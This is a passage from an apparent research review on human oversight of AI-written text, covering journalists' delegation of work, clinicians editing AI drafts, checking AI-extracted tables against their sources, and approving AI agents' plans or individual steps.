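| Gathering information | Search for outlets, sources, data and earlier coverage | Deciding what to use and how |
| Getting feedback | Flag possible problems and suggest small changes | Deciding which changes to make |
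| Developing ideas | Suggest headlines and email titles | The central idea of the story |
| Writing the text | Very little | The first draft, the opening and their own voice |

Nishal and colleagues explain these preferences by distinguishing two kinds of agency. Causal agency is control over making decisions and carrying them out. Identity-based agency concerns whether the work fits a person's professional values and how it shapes those values over time. A journalist who lets AI search for experts no longer carries out the search but still decides whom to interview. If AI wrote her draft, she would still have the final decision, since she could edit or discard it. But several interviewees said that they work out what a story is about by writing the first draft, so they would lose some of their understanding of the story if AI wrote it.

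Their concerns about identity went beyond any single pitch. They wanted to develop their skills and a recognisable voice, and to take pride in an idea because it was theirs. One thought that sending an editor an AI-written opening would present a false, more capable version of themselves. The two kinds of agency also affect each other. Experienced journalists said they could quickly judge sources suggested by AI, but they had learned to do so by finding sources themselves.

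People differed in what they would delegate to AI. One journalist enjoyed working out the right outlet and so had less reason to delegate that task. Others could imagine using an AI-written draft when they were exhausted, short of money or afraid of rejection, though they saw this as a compromise.

Interviews about imagined tools reveal what people value, but they are weak evidence of what people would do with a working tool and a deadline. They also cannot show whether using AI would erode a journalist's skill or voice. Testing that would require following the same journalists for months or years.

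### Whether the power to reject is enough

Many of the writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed believed they were in control because they could reject any suggestion. The researchers disagree, because writers could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them. The journalists were satisfied with being able to ignore suggestions when AI gave feedback or searched for sources, but not when it produced central ideas or drafts.

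The argument for the power to reject suggestions is that nothing enters the text without the writer's consent. Some writers turned down suggestions that did not match their experience, and one noticed the assistant's bias and wrote against it. A writer who adopts a colleague's good point keeps control of the essay, and it is not obvious why adopting a machine's good point should be different. If people still stand by their text after learning how it came about, as some interviewees did during the replay, their sense of control may not have been mistaken.

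One weakness of this argument is that writers must read a suggestion to consent to it, and two interviewees had stopped reading every suggestion to the end. A more basic problem is that a writer who rejects a sentence still has its subject in mind. The best evidence for this is the shift in the words people typed themselves, although that evidence is partly correlational. A journalist similarly said that once they had a chatbot's headline or angle in mind, it was hard to see the story any other way.

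Much of the disagreement is about what a writer is supposed to control. A careful writer who can reject suggestions controls which statements appear in the text, but has much less control over which subjects it covers, because someone busy judging suggestions may never think of the alternatives. This hardly matters for a headline, since everyone has read the same short article. It matters more for the insurance analyst, whose readers may rely on her to raise problems nobody has mentioned. If she accepts only true sentences about premiums and rebuilding costs, she could feel in control of every line and still sign a report that never mentions delays in paying claims.

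Writers can keep more control over the subject by thinking of their own points before they see the AI's. Several journalists wanted to explore an idea themselves before asking for AI input. Qin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which AI help reduced people's number of ideas, autonomy and ownership when they had not first come up with ideas on their own. An assistant that shows suggestions whenever the writer pauses makes this harder, because writers often pause to think of what to say next.

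## Clinicians who edit AI drafts

Clinicians use AI to draft replies to patients, visit notes and discharge documents. Mistakes in these drafts can harm patients, so studies of clinicians can compare how much control they feel with how many errors they catch.

### Three ways to answer a patient

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, such as whether a patient can swim afterwards. Each doctor answered 48 questions, 16 by writing from scratch, 16 by editing a GPT-4o draft directly, and 16 by typing instructions for the model to revise a draft that the doctor could not edit. Three different doctors answered each question, one by each method, giving 432 answers in all. Two of the other doctors then rated each answer without knowing which method had been used.

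| | Writing from scratch | Editing directly | Instructing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Drafts that the doctor changed | – | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Average length of the answer | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

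The raters scored both kinds of AI-assisted answer higher for accuracy, completeness and safety than answers written without AI. They considered answers revised by instruction slightly safer than directly edited ones, but the two did not differ significantly in accuracy or completeness.

The time savings came mostly from drafts that doctors left unchanged. When they changed a draft, direct editing took about as long as writing from scratch, and instructing took significantly longer. The averages imply that doctors spent about 21 seconds on an unchanged draft in the editing condition and 25 seconds in the instructing condition. The drafts were roughly 60 words long, so doctors had time to read them through. One reading may be enough for these surgeons, who all did at least ten cataract operations a week.

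Doctors found instructing the least demanding method, both mentally and physically, and writing from scratch the most demanding. Instructing was rated easiest even though it was the slowest way to change a draft, perhaps because the ratings also covered drafts that needed no changes. The researchers asked the doctors which method they preferred but do not report the totals. In group discussions, one doctor disliked direct editing because any new sentence had to match the AI's style, while others preferred writing from scratch because they could tailor the answer to the patient.

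The study had only nine participants, so it is weak evidence for small differences, though it is good evidence for large ones, such as AI-assisted answers being more than three times as long as those written without AI. The statistical analysis accounted for some doctors being faster or better overall, but not for some benefiting more than others from a particular method. The habits of one or two doctors could therefore explain the small safety advantage of instructing over editing. All nine doctors worked for the same hospital group, and no patients rated the answers.

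### What editing adds to a draft

The study by Sharma and colleagues cannot show whether the doctors' changes improved the drafts, because nobody rated the drafts before the doctors saw them. In the direct-editing condition, 76 per cent of the answers were the AI's text unchanged, so the quality comparison was mostly between GPT-4o's answers and very short ones typed by doctors.

Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised pilot trial in Kyoto, reported in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*. Seventeen ophthalmology physicians produced a discharge summary and a referral for each of six invented patients. Eight edited AI drafts, and nine wrote the documents themselves using similar templates. Specialists who did not know the source of each document scored its overall quality from 0 to 10. They also scored the unedited AI drafts.

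| Document | Physician alone | Unedited AI draft | AI draft edited by a physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Discharge referral | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

Editing raised the average score by 1.8 points for summaries and 2.7 for referrals. In the main analysis, the edited referrals were significantly better than the ones physicians wrote alone, but the edited summaries were not. Working from an AI draft saved about 59 seconds on a summary and added about 53 seconds to a referral, though neither difference was significant. Takayama and colleagues suggest that referrals vary more in how physicians tell the patient's story, so a draft based on a fixed template needs more rewriting.

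The drafts came from a small model chosen for speed, so they left a lot of room for improvement, and editing a better draft might add less. The quality scores are also uncertain because only one specialist rated each case, and the specialists often guessed correctly whether a physician had used AI. The department running the trial had also helped develop the tool.

### Direct editing and revision by instruction

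Editing an AI draft directly is more precise than instructing the model to revise it, even when the doctor wants the same change. If she tells the model to delete a sentence, for example, it could also alter the rest of the answer.

Sharma and colleagues found that the model did not carry out 5 of 134 instructions as the doctor intended. One doctor asked it to remove the third sentence, but it removed the second. Another asked it to remove the second and fourth sentences, but it removed only the second. The fourth sentence then became the third, so the doctor had to refer to it by its new number in the next instruction.

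Letting the model change the rest of the answer also had advantages. It could fit a new point into the text, correct the grammar and remove a mistake everywhere it appeared. Doctors who edited directly had to do all this themselves, and nine of their answers contained informal phrasing or mistakes in grammar or punctuation. The researchers found no such problems in the answers that the model revised from instructions.

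Neither method suited large changes. Doctors who disagreed with most of a draft deleted it and started again if they could edit it, and sometimes typed a whole new answer into the instruction box if they couldn't. Long drafts were also tedious to fix by instruction, because doctors often wanted to change several points and gave one instruction for each. They needed an average of 2.6 instructions per changed draft, and a maximum of seven, which two drafts required. On a phone, however, giving instructions was easier than moving a cursor around the text, and all three doctors who had used a phone preferred giving instructions on it.

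How the system displays changes matters more when the model makes them. The study's interface marked additions in green and deletions in struck-through red, and doctors could return to earlier versions. They said this helped them notice and reverse the model's mistakes. Without the markings, they would have had to compare 60 words with the previous version after every instruction. In a ten-page report, a stray change would be much harder to find. But the markings show only what changed since the previous version, so they do not draw attention to errors in the original draft.

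Doctors changed 35 per cent of the drafts when instructing the model and 24 per cent when editing directly. Perhaps they made more small improvements when the model did the rewriting. The study did not measure sense of control, but the doctors' comments suggest that the two methods give different kinds. Direct editing gives certainty about the wording, while instructing takes less effort but leaves some doubt about what the model will do, which one doctor called "the uncertainty of how my instruction will be interpreted".

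### Leaving a draft alone

The ophthalmologists generally described the drafts as accurate, and one said that the AI "didn't make any blunders". But some drafts were clearly wrong. In one, doctors corrected the false statement that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery. In another, they corrected an instruction to fast for six hours, which suits general anaesthesia. Most cataract patients have a local anaesthetic and need to fast for only two hours.

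The doctors were less strict about advice they merely disagreed with. One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in advice that they could do so after one because it was "not completely wrong". The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed similarly accepted suggestions they agreed with instead of asking what they wanted to say. Sharma and colleagues treat the doctors' behaviour as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output. But another doctor pointed out that surgeons give different advice about follow-up visits and that a hospital would want their advice to be consistent. An unedited answer may therefore reflect a reasonable compromise.

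To see which errors clinicians miss, researchers can plant errors in the drafts (seeding) or have experts look for errors the AI made itself. The second approach uses real errors, but there may be very few of them.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one invented treatment in 50 AI drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who edited that draft removed the error, and the least experienced left it in. With only six physicians and one error, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36 to over 99 per cent. The physicians rated the tool highly for consistency, coherence and saving time, but had moderate concerns about patient safety.

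The researchers also found six omissions in the drafts. When the same six physicians wrote notes on those cases by hand, they left out the same information 58 per cent of the time. The researchers took this to mean that much of the omitted information was unimportant. Omissions are also difficult to count as errors because somebody has to decide what a note should contain.

Drafts that receive fewer edits can still contain more errors afterwards. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, resident doctors edited physician-written and AI-written summaries of patients' hospital stays to bring them up to a common standard. They made over 20 per cent fewer edits to the AI summaries, although these were 25 per cent longer. Senior physicians then judged the two edited sets equal in overall quality. They found the AI summaries more complete,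 but rated them about one point worse on a ten-point scale for invented or distorted content. Most of these errors were minor, such as events in the wrong order.

### Visible mistakes and missing advice

Clinicians may reject AI drafts with obvious flaws but accept ones that read well and lack an important warning. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an AI checker to look for errors in draft replies to patients. The checker found 0.27 errors per draft in those that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they didn't. But the drafts they used had a higher proportion of subtle errors in clinical reasoning, such as not telling a patient when to seek urgent care. These errors may not have reached patients, because clinicians could have corrected the drafts before sending them, and the AI checker could have been wrong.

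Human checks can work very well for some errors. The review *For the record* reports that they reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 per cent to 7.8 per cent. But a misheard word is often easier to spot because it makes no sense in context, so checks may work less well on fluent text from a language model.

Clinicians can find omissions when asked to look for them. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians tried a tool that listens to a visit and drafts the note. They assessed 356 notes using a questionnaire that asked about omissions, invented content and other errors, and reported omissions in 18 per cent of the notes and invented content in 11.5 per cent. The physicians could probably compare the notes with their own memory of the visits. Asking reviewers to look for omissions may help, but only if they have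 some way of knowing what the draft should contain.

### Why edit counts are hard to interpret

Most systems can easily record how much a clinician changes a draft, so edits are a tempting measure of oversight. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live trials used few of the AI's draft replies and edited nearly all of the ones they used. The Indian doctors, by contrast, left most drafts unchanged. One likely reason is that they were answering general questions, while a reply to a real patient often depends on that person's medical history. They also knew that no patient was waiting for the answer.

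As in the study of Dutch policy experts, the amount of editing is a poor guide to how careful people are, partly because many edits are a matter of taste. Across both AI conditions, the Indian doctors made 63 deletions, 43 additions and 27 corrections, and they often deleted accurate but unnecessary detail. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) finds that preferences vary considerably between clinicians, so one doctor could leave a reply unchanged while another makes several edits. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians corrected drug doses and test details but also turned paragraphs into lists and moved text between sections. Measuring the percentage of text changed gives every changed word equal weight, though correcting one dose may matter more than rearranging a page.

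Editing for style still takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large patient-portal study in which errors and unnecessary details in AI drafts could leave physicians with more editing to do. The review of patient portals likewise found no consistent time savings, though many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their burden.

### Trust in one's own control

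Some clinicians trust an AI system because they trust themselves to control it. Kuang, Pope and Zhang (2026) interviewed 18 therapists in the United States for *Psychotherapists’ Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*. The therapists trusted AI when they could write the prompts, review the output and delete whatever they did not want, an attitude the paper calls a "hand on the wheel" rule. One explained, "I trust myself to be a good prompter". They were less confident about clients using the same tools, or about trainees who might never learn to write notes themselves. This suggests that their trust was not only in the technology, since it depended so much on who was using it.

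The therapists' trust also depended on the task. Many were comfortable with AI suggesting homework for a client, because they could easily correct a poor suggestion. One would not ask ChatGPT to work out what was wrong with a client and relied on colleagues for that. Kuang and colleagues conclude that therapists want to keep the judgements that define their profession, and that the power to edit or veto is not enough. The science journalists interviewed about pitches similarly refused to hand over the central idea of a story.

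Giving people control over one part of a system can make them trust it without making its output more accurate. One therapist trusted a note-taking tool because it let users delete session transcripts, and would have distrusted it if the company had removed that option. Deleting a transcript protects the client's privacy, but it doesn't correct the note, and it removes the record that someone could later use to check the note.

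Prompting has a different weakness. Kuang and colleagues warn that therapists who believe they are steering the AI may receive output that reinforces what they already think. Suppose a therapist asks for exercises for a client with anxiety when the client's main problem is depression. The AI may produce excellent exercises for anxiety, and if the therapist takes them as confirmation of her view, her control over the output has made her mistake harder to notice.

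The therapists were volunteers and may have been more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. The researchers learned from the interviews why the therapists felt able to trust AI, but did not observe them checking anything and so could not tell how often that trust was justified.

### Whether confidence replaces checking

An obvious objection to this kind of trust is that people who can check a text may not do so. A junior doctor interviewed for *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* said that "you need to go back and review everything" before using an AI-written note. Many clinicians do not. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI for documentation at least weekly. These regular users reported checking an average of 70 per cent of the AI's output line by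 line. Almost two-thirds of them had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care.

Users who trusted the AI's accuracy more checked less of its output (correlation −0.31, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.53 to −0.06), though the relationship could be fairly strong or almost absent. Trust may make people check less, but people who rarely check also find fewer errors and so have less reason to lose trust. Users who had found a serious error checked 74 per cent of the output, compared with 64 per cent for those who had not. The error may have made them more careful, or they may have found it because they were already careful.

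Stoiacovici and colleagues also offer a reply to the objection. Experienced users may check the documents and passages where they expect errors and skim the rest, which would be a sensible use of limited time. The users were wary of the technology. Their average trust in its accuracy was only 44 out of 100, and 73 per cent were concerned about factual errors. The therapists' refusal to use AI for their most important judgements also supports this reply, because it limited the harm an unnoticed error could do.

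But selective checking works only if clinicians can tell which drafts are risky. They probably can when a draft contains drug doses or dates, which they know are common sources of error, but they are less likely to notice that a fluent letter is missing a warning. Most of the Romanian users used AI for discharge summaries and referral letters, which other clinicians rely on when they take over a patient's care. A hospital could test whether its staff choose the right drafts to check by comparing a sample of unchecked documents with the patients' records.

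## Checking finished answers against their sources

Clinicians can often check a draft against what they remember of the patient. Someone reviewing a report on unfamiliar documents has to rely on what the system displays beside the text, so that display strongly affects how hard a full review is. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied the display in an experiment on data extraction, in which an AI system pulls particular facts from documents to fill in a table. Medical researchers use such tables for systematic reviews, and lawyers use them to search large collections of evidence.

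### Three ways to check a table

The 162 participants, members of the American public, checked tables based on three news articles about protecting threatened animals. Each table had five entries: where the study took place, what digital technology it used, what threatens the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. The language model had got all 15 entries right, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong versions and swapped some of them in. One wrong version placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. On average, 30 per cent of the entries people saw were wrong.

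Participants marked each entry as correct or incorrect. Only one group of 54 could open the whole article. Another 54 saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the entry, and the remaining 54 saw an AI-written explanation of the entry.

| Average | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
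| Entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong entries accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right entries rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Confidence in own judgements, 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that filled in the table, 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Workload, 0 to 20 | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

The two calculated rows are derived from the rows above them, assuming that exactly 30 per cent of the entries were wrong. If people accept a share *w* of the wrong entries, the share of all entries they accept is the right entries they accept plus 0.3*w*. The share they judge correctly is those same right entries plus 0.3(1 − *w*). The first share minus the second is 0.6*w* − 0.3. For people who read explanations, this difference is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so *w* is about 0.6. This is consistent with Irons and colleagues' own test, in which people who had explanations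 were significantly worse at judging wrong entries than either of the other groups.

The differences in overall accuracy were not significant (p = 0.08), so reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. Because most entries were right, someone who accepted nearly everything would still score fairly well. If only 10 per cent of the entries had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, those given explanations would have accepted 60 per cent of the errors and still had the highest accuracy, about 92 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for those given the whole article and 84 per cent for those given the passages.

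Passages and explanations both saved time and effort compared with whole articles. At these speeds, tracing the hundred claims in the analyst's ten-page report on flood cover would take 76 minutes with whole articles, 55 with passages and 42 with explanations. Her documents are longer than a news article, so she would probably save more.

### How each aid changes the task

A reviewer given the whole article has to find the relevant part, read it and compare it with the entry. Showing only passages of a few paragraphs removes the search, but the reviewer still has to make the comparison. If the reviewer sees an explanation of the entry instead of the source, they can judge whether the explanation makes sense, but not whether it represents the article accurately.

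Passages have a weakness because the search used the words of the entry. This often finds the paragraph that supports a true entry, but for a false entry it finds paragraphs with similar words, which may not contain the right answer. Reviewers then have to judge the entry from three paragraphs that neither confirm nor contradict it. Irons and colleagues speculate that people tended to reject entries they could not confirm, which would explain why people with passages rejected more correct entries than people with the whole article did.

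Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on what the analyst does with a rejected entry. If she rejects a correct claim about rebuilding costs, she may lose a few minutes confirming it in the full document, but if she has no time to check and deletes it, the report loses accurate information.

The aids mattered more for some entries than for others. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups when the entry was a single fact, such as the location. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with an explanation. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The analysis was exploratory, but the pattern makes sense because the evidence for a list of threats may be spread over more than three paragraphs.

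### Why an explanation can raise acceptance

The explanations mostly supported the entries because the researchers had instructed the model to justify each one. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. Participants therefore had good reason to treat a one-sided defence as an independent check.

Sometimes the model explained why a wrong entry was wrong instead of defending it, and the researchers left these explanations in. Anyone who followed the explanations would have rejected those entries and accepted the rest. The 60 per cent figure may therefore reflect how often the model defended an error as much as how carefully people read. If the model had been told to look for mistakes, it might have helped people find more of them.

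Irons and colleagues explain the difference using the functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished. Retrieving passages automates information gathering but leaves the decision to the person. An explanation that takes a side also automates part of the decision, and earlier research on automation suggests that people then become less engaged and worse at noticing errors.

The explanations also made people trust the AI that had filled in the table much more, although all three groups trusted their aid about equally. The table was equally accurate for everyone, so its quality cannot account for the extra trust. Across all participants, those who trusted that AI more also accepted more entries (correlation 0.57), whereas trust in the aid had no significant relationship with acceptance. People rated their trust only at the end, so trust may have led them to accept more entries, or accepting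 many entries, such as 13 of 15, may have given them reason to trust the AI more.

These results describe people who used the aids, because the researchers excluded articles for which a participant had hardly opened the aid and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. In an office, some reviewers would not open the source at all. However, the participants had no stake in the data, and a professional who will use the table may be harder to persuade. Irons and colleagues propose testing explanations that present a case for and against an answer without recommending a decision.

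### Highlights and coloured quotes

Two studies tested aids for checking sources on professionals. Both found higher trust, but neither tested whether people caught more errors.

Ravi and Sindhgatta (2025), in *Exploring Trust & Transparency in AI*, tested a retrieval system with 50 finance professionals. The system answered questions from each source separately and labelled its confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. It could also highlight the parts of the source documents it had used. The confidence labels alone did not significantly increase trust (p = 0.080), but labels and highlighting together did (p = 0.0036). Highlighting also improved people's understanding of how the system reached its answers (p = 0.0021).

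Ravi concludes that highlighting builds trust better than confidence labels do. This is plausible, but the p-values do not establish it, because the two effects could be similar in size. Highlighting was also added on top of the labels, so its effect on trust without them is unknown. The improvement in understanding was also self-reported. An analyst who can see which passage an answer came from may feel that she understands the answer without noticing that "may" in the passage has become "will" in the answer.

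Fifteen of the professionals wanted control over the system's sources, for example by making a shortlist of reports they trusted, and 27 valued being able to branch off from a report to ask further questions about it. These questions could be a form of checking or just a convenient way to explore.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, recorded what people did as well as what they felt. Twenty-six creative professionals, including journalists, film-makers and game designers, developed climate-related stories with an AI system that quoted from 162 research documents. Each person used two versions of the system for 20 minutes each. Both versions had numbered citations that opened the source. One also underlined every quote in green, yellow or red according to how closely it matched the source, and opened the document at the right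 place when the user clicked on a quote.

| Average per person | Citations only | Citations and coloured quotes | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, 1 to 7 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 0.036 |
| Times the pointer rested on a quote or citation | 3.5 | 21.4 | < 0.001 |
| Sources opened | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.256 |
| Sources opened for under 30 seconds | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.040 |
| Ease of checking, 1 to 7 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 0.673 |
| Ease of intervening, 1 to 7 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.004 |
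| Perceived control, 1 to 7 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 0.069 |

Xu and colleagues interpret the sixfold increase in pointer movements as more checking. But 525 of the 555 movements in the coloured version were over the underlined quotes, which did nothing in the other version. People moved the pointer over the numbered citations only about 30 times, compared with about 90 in the version without colours. They may have replaced one way of checking with another, and some probably just moved the pointer across a quote while reading. Opening a source is stronger evidence of checking, but the increase in source openings was not significant.

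The colours did direct attention to quotes that were usually wrong. People rested the pointer on each low-confidence quote 3.2 times on average, and on each high-confidence quote 0.9 times. The researchers checked all 84 yellow and red quotes and found that 79 were wrong, including 37 that the model had invented and 36 that it had attributed to the wrong source. However, it is unclear from their questionnaires, logs and interviews whether the writers removed these quotes from their stories.

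The higher trust may have been justified, because about 94 per cent of the system's 1,340 quotes matched the documents closely enough to be marked green. But a green line means only that the words appear in the document. The document may be out of date, or the quote may not support the AI's point. One participant described the system's responses about hydrogen as misleading and factually incorrect.

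People also found it easier to intervene when they had the coloured quotes, though these gave them no new way to change the AI's text. This is perhaps because the same editing tools feel more useful when people know where the problems are. The coloured version included a map of how the documents related to each other, but only six people clicked on it, so it probably contributed little.

### Customising answers and the intention to check them

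In *Unveiling the Nature of Generative AI Customization*, Lee, Hua and Alayoubi of Pennsylvania State University tested whether customising an AI's responses makes people less inclined to check its facts. They expected customisation to make people feel more in control, and that this feeling would lead them to find the AI more credible and so check it less.

The 194 participants asked Google's chatbot Gemini four controversial health questions. The researchers told one group to customise the responses, invited another to explore the customisation options if they wished, and gave a third no way to customise them. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about their sense of control, their satisfaction, how credible they found Gemini and whether they intended to check its answers.

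Only part of the prediction was right. Customising increased people's sense of control, which was associated with greater satisfaction and credibility. But credibility had no effect on the intention to check, and people who felt more in control intended to check more. Lee and colleagues suggest that a sense of control empowers people to verify what they read. People may also check more because they feel responsible for an answer they helped shape.

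The increase in credibility is less welcome, because changing the length or tone of a health answer does not make it more accurate and so gives people no good reason to believe it more. The study also leaves open how much people would actually check. Checking takes time, so people may check less than they intend to, and the Romanian hospital staff who trusted AI's accuracy more reported checking less.

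Sense of control also may not have caused the intention to check. Lee and colleagues randomly assigned people to customise or not, but they could only measure how much control people felt. People who generally take charge of things may report both more control and a stronger intention to check. Their results are therefore better evidence that control doesn't make people complacent than that it makes them careful.

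### Readers who are told that a person has checked

Most readers of a reviewed document have no part in the review. They may see a note that a person has validated the content, and must decide how much to rely on that note.

In *Ties of Trust*, Paraschou, Karamanidis and colleagues (2025) asked 29 people in Greece, most of them under 25, to judge charts that ChatGPT had produced from election speeches. Everyone saw two charts of how polarising the speeches were. The researchers told 14 people that ChatGPT had made both charts using different approaches, and the other 15 that humans had validated the second. Finally, they told everyone that data journalists had validated the second chart, and asked them about it again.

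| Average agreement that the results are accurate, 1 to 5 | No claim of human validation at first | Second chart described as human-validated |
|---|---|---|
| First chart | 2.86 | 2.93 |
| Second chart | 3.50 | 3.93 |
| Second chart, after hearing about the journalists | 3.86 | 3.93 |

Paraschou and colleagues conclude that human involvement significantly increases trust. Among people who heard about human validation, ratings rose by one point from the first chart to the second. But ratings also rose by 0.64 among people who had heard nothing about it, so most of the increase probably came from the charts themselves. It is fairer to compare the two groups' ratings of the second chart before anyone had heard about the journalists. These differed by 0.43 points, with a margin of error of about 0.45, so the claim of human validation may have raised perceived accuracy moderately or hardly at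 all.

The identity of the reviewers also seems to have mattered. People who knew that humans had validated the chart did not give higher ratings when they were also told that the reviewers were journalists. In interviews, some participants worried that journalists would be politically biased, and one thought that a machine could be more objective than a person. Claims of human review may therefore help less on contested subjects, where readers care about who the reviewer is.

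At an earlier stage, the researchers showed these readers ChatGPT's analysis of which topics politicians had discussed, and 27 of the 29 pressed a button to read the original speech. Some were curious and others did not trust the analysis.

*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment in which readers knew that AI had been involved. In it, 69 people with machine learning expertise evaluated abstracts of research papers. Each abstract had three versions: the authors' original, one that a language model generated from the full paper, and the original as edited by the model. Half of the design disclosed each version's origin, and the other half had readers guess it.

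Readers could not reliably tell the versions apart, though they were confident they could. They rated abstracts written by people and edited by AI highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and those written by AI alone lowest. Believing that a person had written an abstract also generally led them to rate it higher.

Readers who have to guess whether AI wrote an abstract, however, may base the guess on their opinion of the text, for example by deciding that AI wrote it because it seems vague. Disclosure experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide which participants are told about the use of AI. Akpinar and colleagues cite earlier work of this kind, including 13 experiments in which disclosing the use of AI consistently reduced trust in the people or organisations that had used it.

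In the version readers liked most, a person wrote the abstract and a machine revised it. Most oversight studies reverse these roles, so the result does not show that readers would prefer an AI draft revised by a person. Readers also judged the abstracts without checking them against the papers, so a polished abstract with an exaggerated result could have scored well.

Readers cannot tell from the label "human-reviewed" how good the review was. In the data-extraction experiment, a person reviewed every table, but about 9 per cent of the accepted entries were wrong when the reviewer had passages, 11 per cent when the reviewer had whole articles and 21 per cent when the reviewer had AI explanations. All three tables could truthfully carry the same label. A more useful label would include what the reviewer had compared the entries with.

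### Attention and incentives at work

Reviewing AI output is becoming a larger part of many jobs, according to *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a study of how more than 20 companies have used generative AI. Armstrong and Shah compare the change to machinists' move from operating a mill by hand to overseeing one that runs a program. Some of the new work is interesting, such as interpreting results and working out what has gone wrong, but some is tedious, particularly reading large amounts of AI-generated text.

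Armstrong and Shah warn of a moral hazard, where one person takes a risk and someone else bears the harm. A worker can save time by handing in impressive-looking AI output without checking it, while whoever relies on her work suffers from the errors. She is unlikely to face consequences, because organisations usually trust their analysts and seldom trace a mistake back to the person who let it through.

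The incentive to review a draft fully can be weak. Suppose, for illustration, that one draft report in five has a serious error that a full review would catch, and that colleagues later notice one in 20 of the errors that get through. An analyst who skips the review will be found out about once in every 100 reports. If her manager also rechecks a random tenth of the reports and catches every serious error in them, she will be found out about three times in 100.

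Armstrong and Shah recommend random checks, modelled on additional airport security screenings, to keep workers attentive and to confirm that the automated system's information is correct. But these checks have to be better than the original review, because a manager who relies on the same AI explanations as the analyst may approve the same errors.

They also argue that reviewers need expertise. An experienced doctor can review an AI-written note quickly because she knows what a proper note looks like. A novice assembling documents for a drug approval, however, could not tell whether the AI's version was reliable. Review time is therefore a poor measure of care, since an expert and a careless reviewer may both finish in a minute.

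These recommendations draw on interviews and earlier research into automation. Armstrong and Shah did not measure whether random checks make reviewers more vigilant, or whether people miss more errors as the day goes on. The data-extraction experiment does not answer these questions either, because it took 17 minutes on average and nearly a third of the entries were wrong. The model's original answers contained no errors, so a reviewer in a real job might approve hundreds of correct entries before finding a wrong one.

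Hallsworth's opinion piece *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* distinguishes the burden of verifying too much from the loss of vigilance when too little happens. A reviewer can have both problems on the same day, and they call for almost opposite remedies. Retrieved passages reduce the amount of reading, but they do not help reviewers stay alert through a long run of correct entries. Planting known errors, as researchers do in some clinical studies, would give reviewers something to find and let employers measure how many they catch. It would also add to the reviewers' work, and someone would have to remove every planted error before anyone used the document.

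## Approving an agent's plan or each of its steps

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to do things, such as booking a flight or sending an email, as well as writing text. A person checking a finished report can reject it before anyone acts on it, but an agent may already have acted by the time someone checks its work. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) add in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* that agents typically carry out several steps in a row, decide with the user who does what, and need ways for the user to supervise and correct them.

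An agent plans by deciding which steps to take and in what order, then executes the plan by turning each step into a specific action, with details such as a flight number and date. It can plan well and execute badly, for example by deciding to book a morning flight and then booking an evening one. A person who approves the plan can consider the whole task before anything happens but sees no results, while someone who approves each step sees exactly what the agent is about to do, but only one step at a time.

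### Six tasks with and without approval

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of involvement with 248 people online. An agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo did six everyday tasks in a simulation, so no real money or bookings were at stake. Depending on their group, participants could change the agent's plan, control its steps, do both, or do neither.

The agent wrote each plan as a numbered list with up to three levels of detail. Participants allowed to edit the plan could rewrite the text, add a step, delete a step and its substeps, or split one step into two. Splitting mattered because the agent turned each top-level step into exactly one action.

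Participants who could control the steps saw each action before the agent carried it out. They could approve it, give written feedback and get a new proposal, or choose the action and fill in the details themselves. If they disliked the result, they could give feedback and have the agent try the step again.

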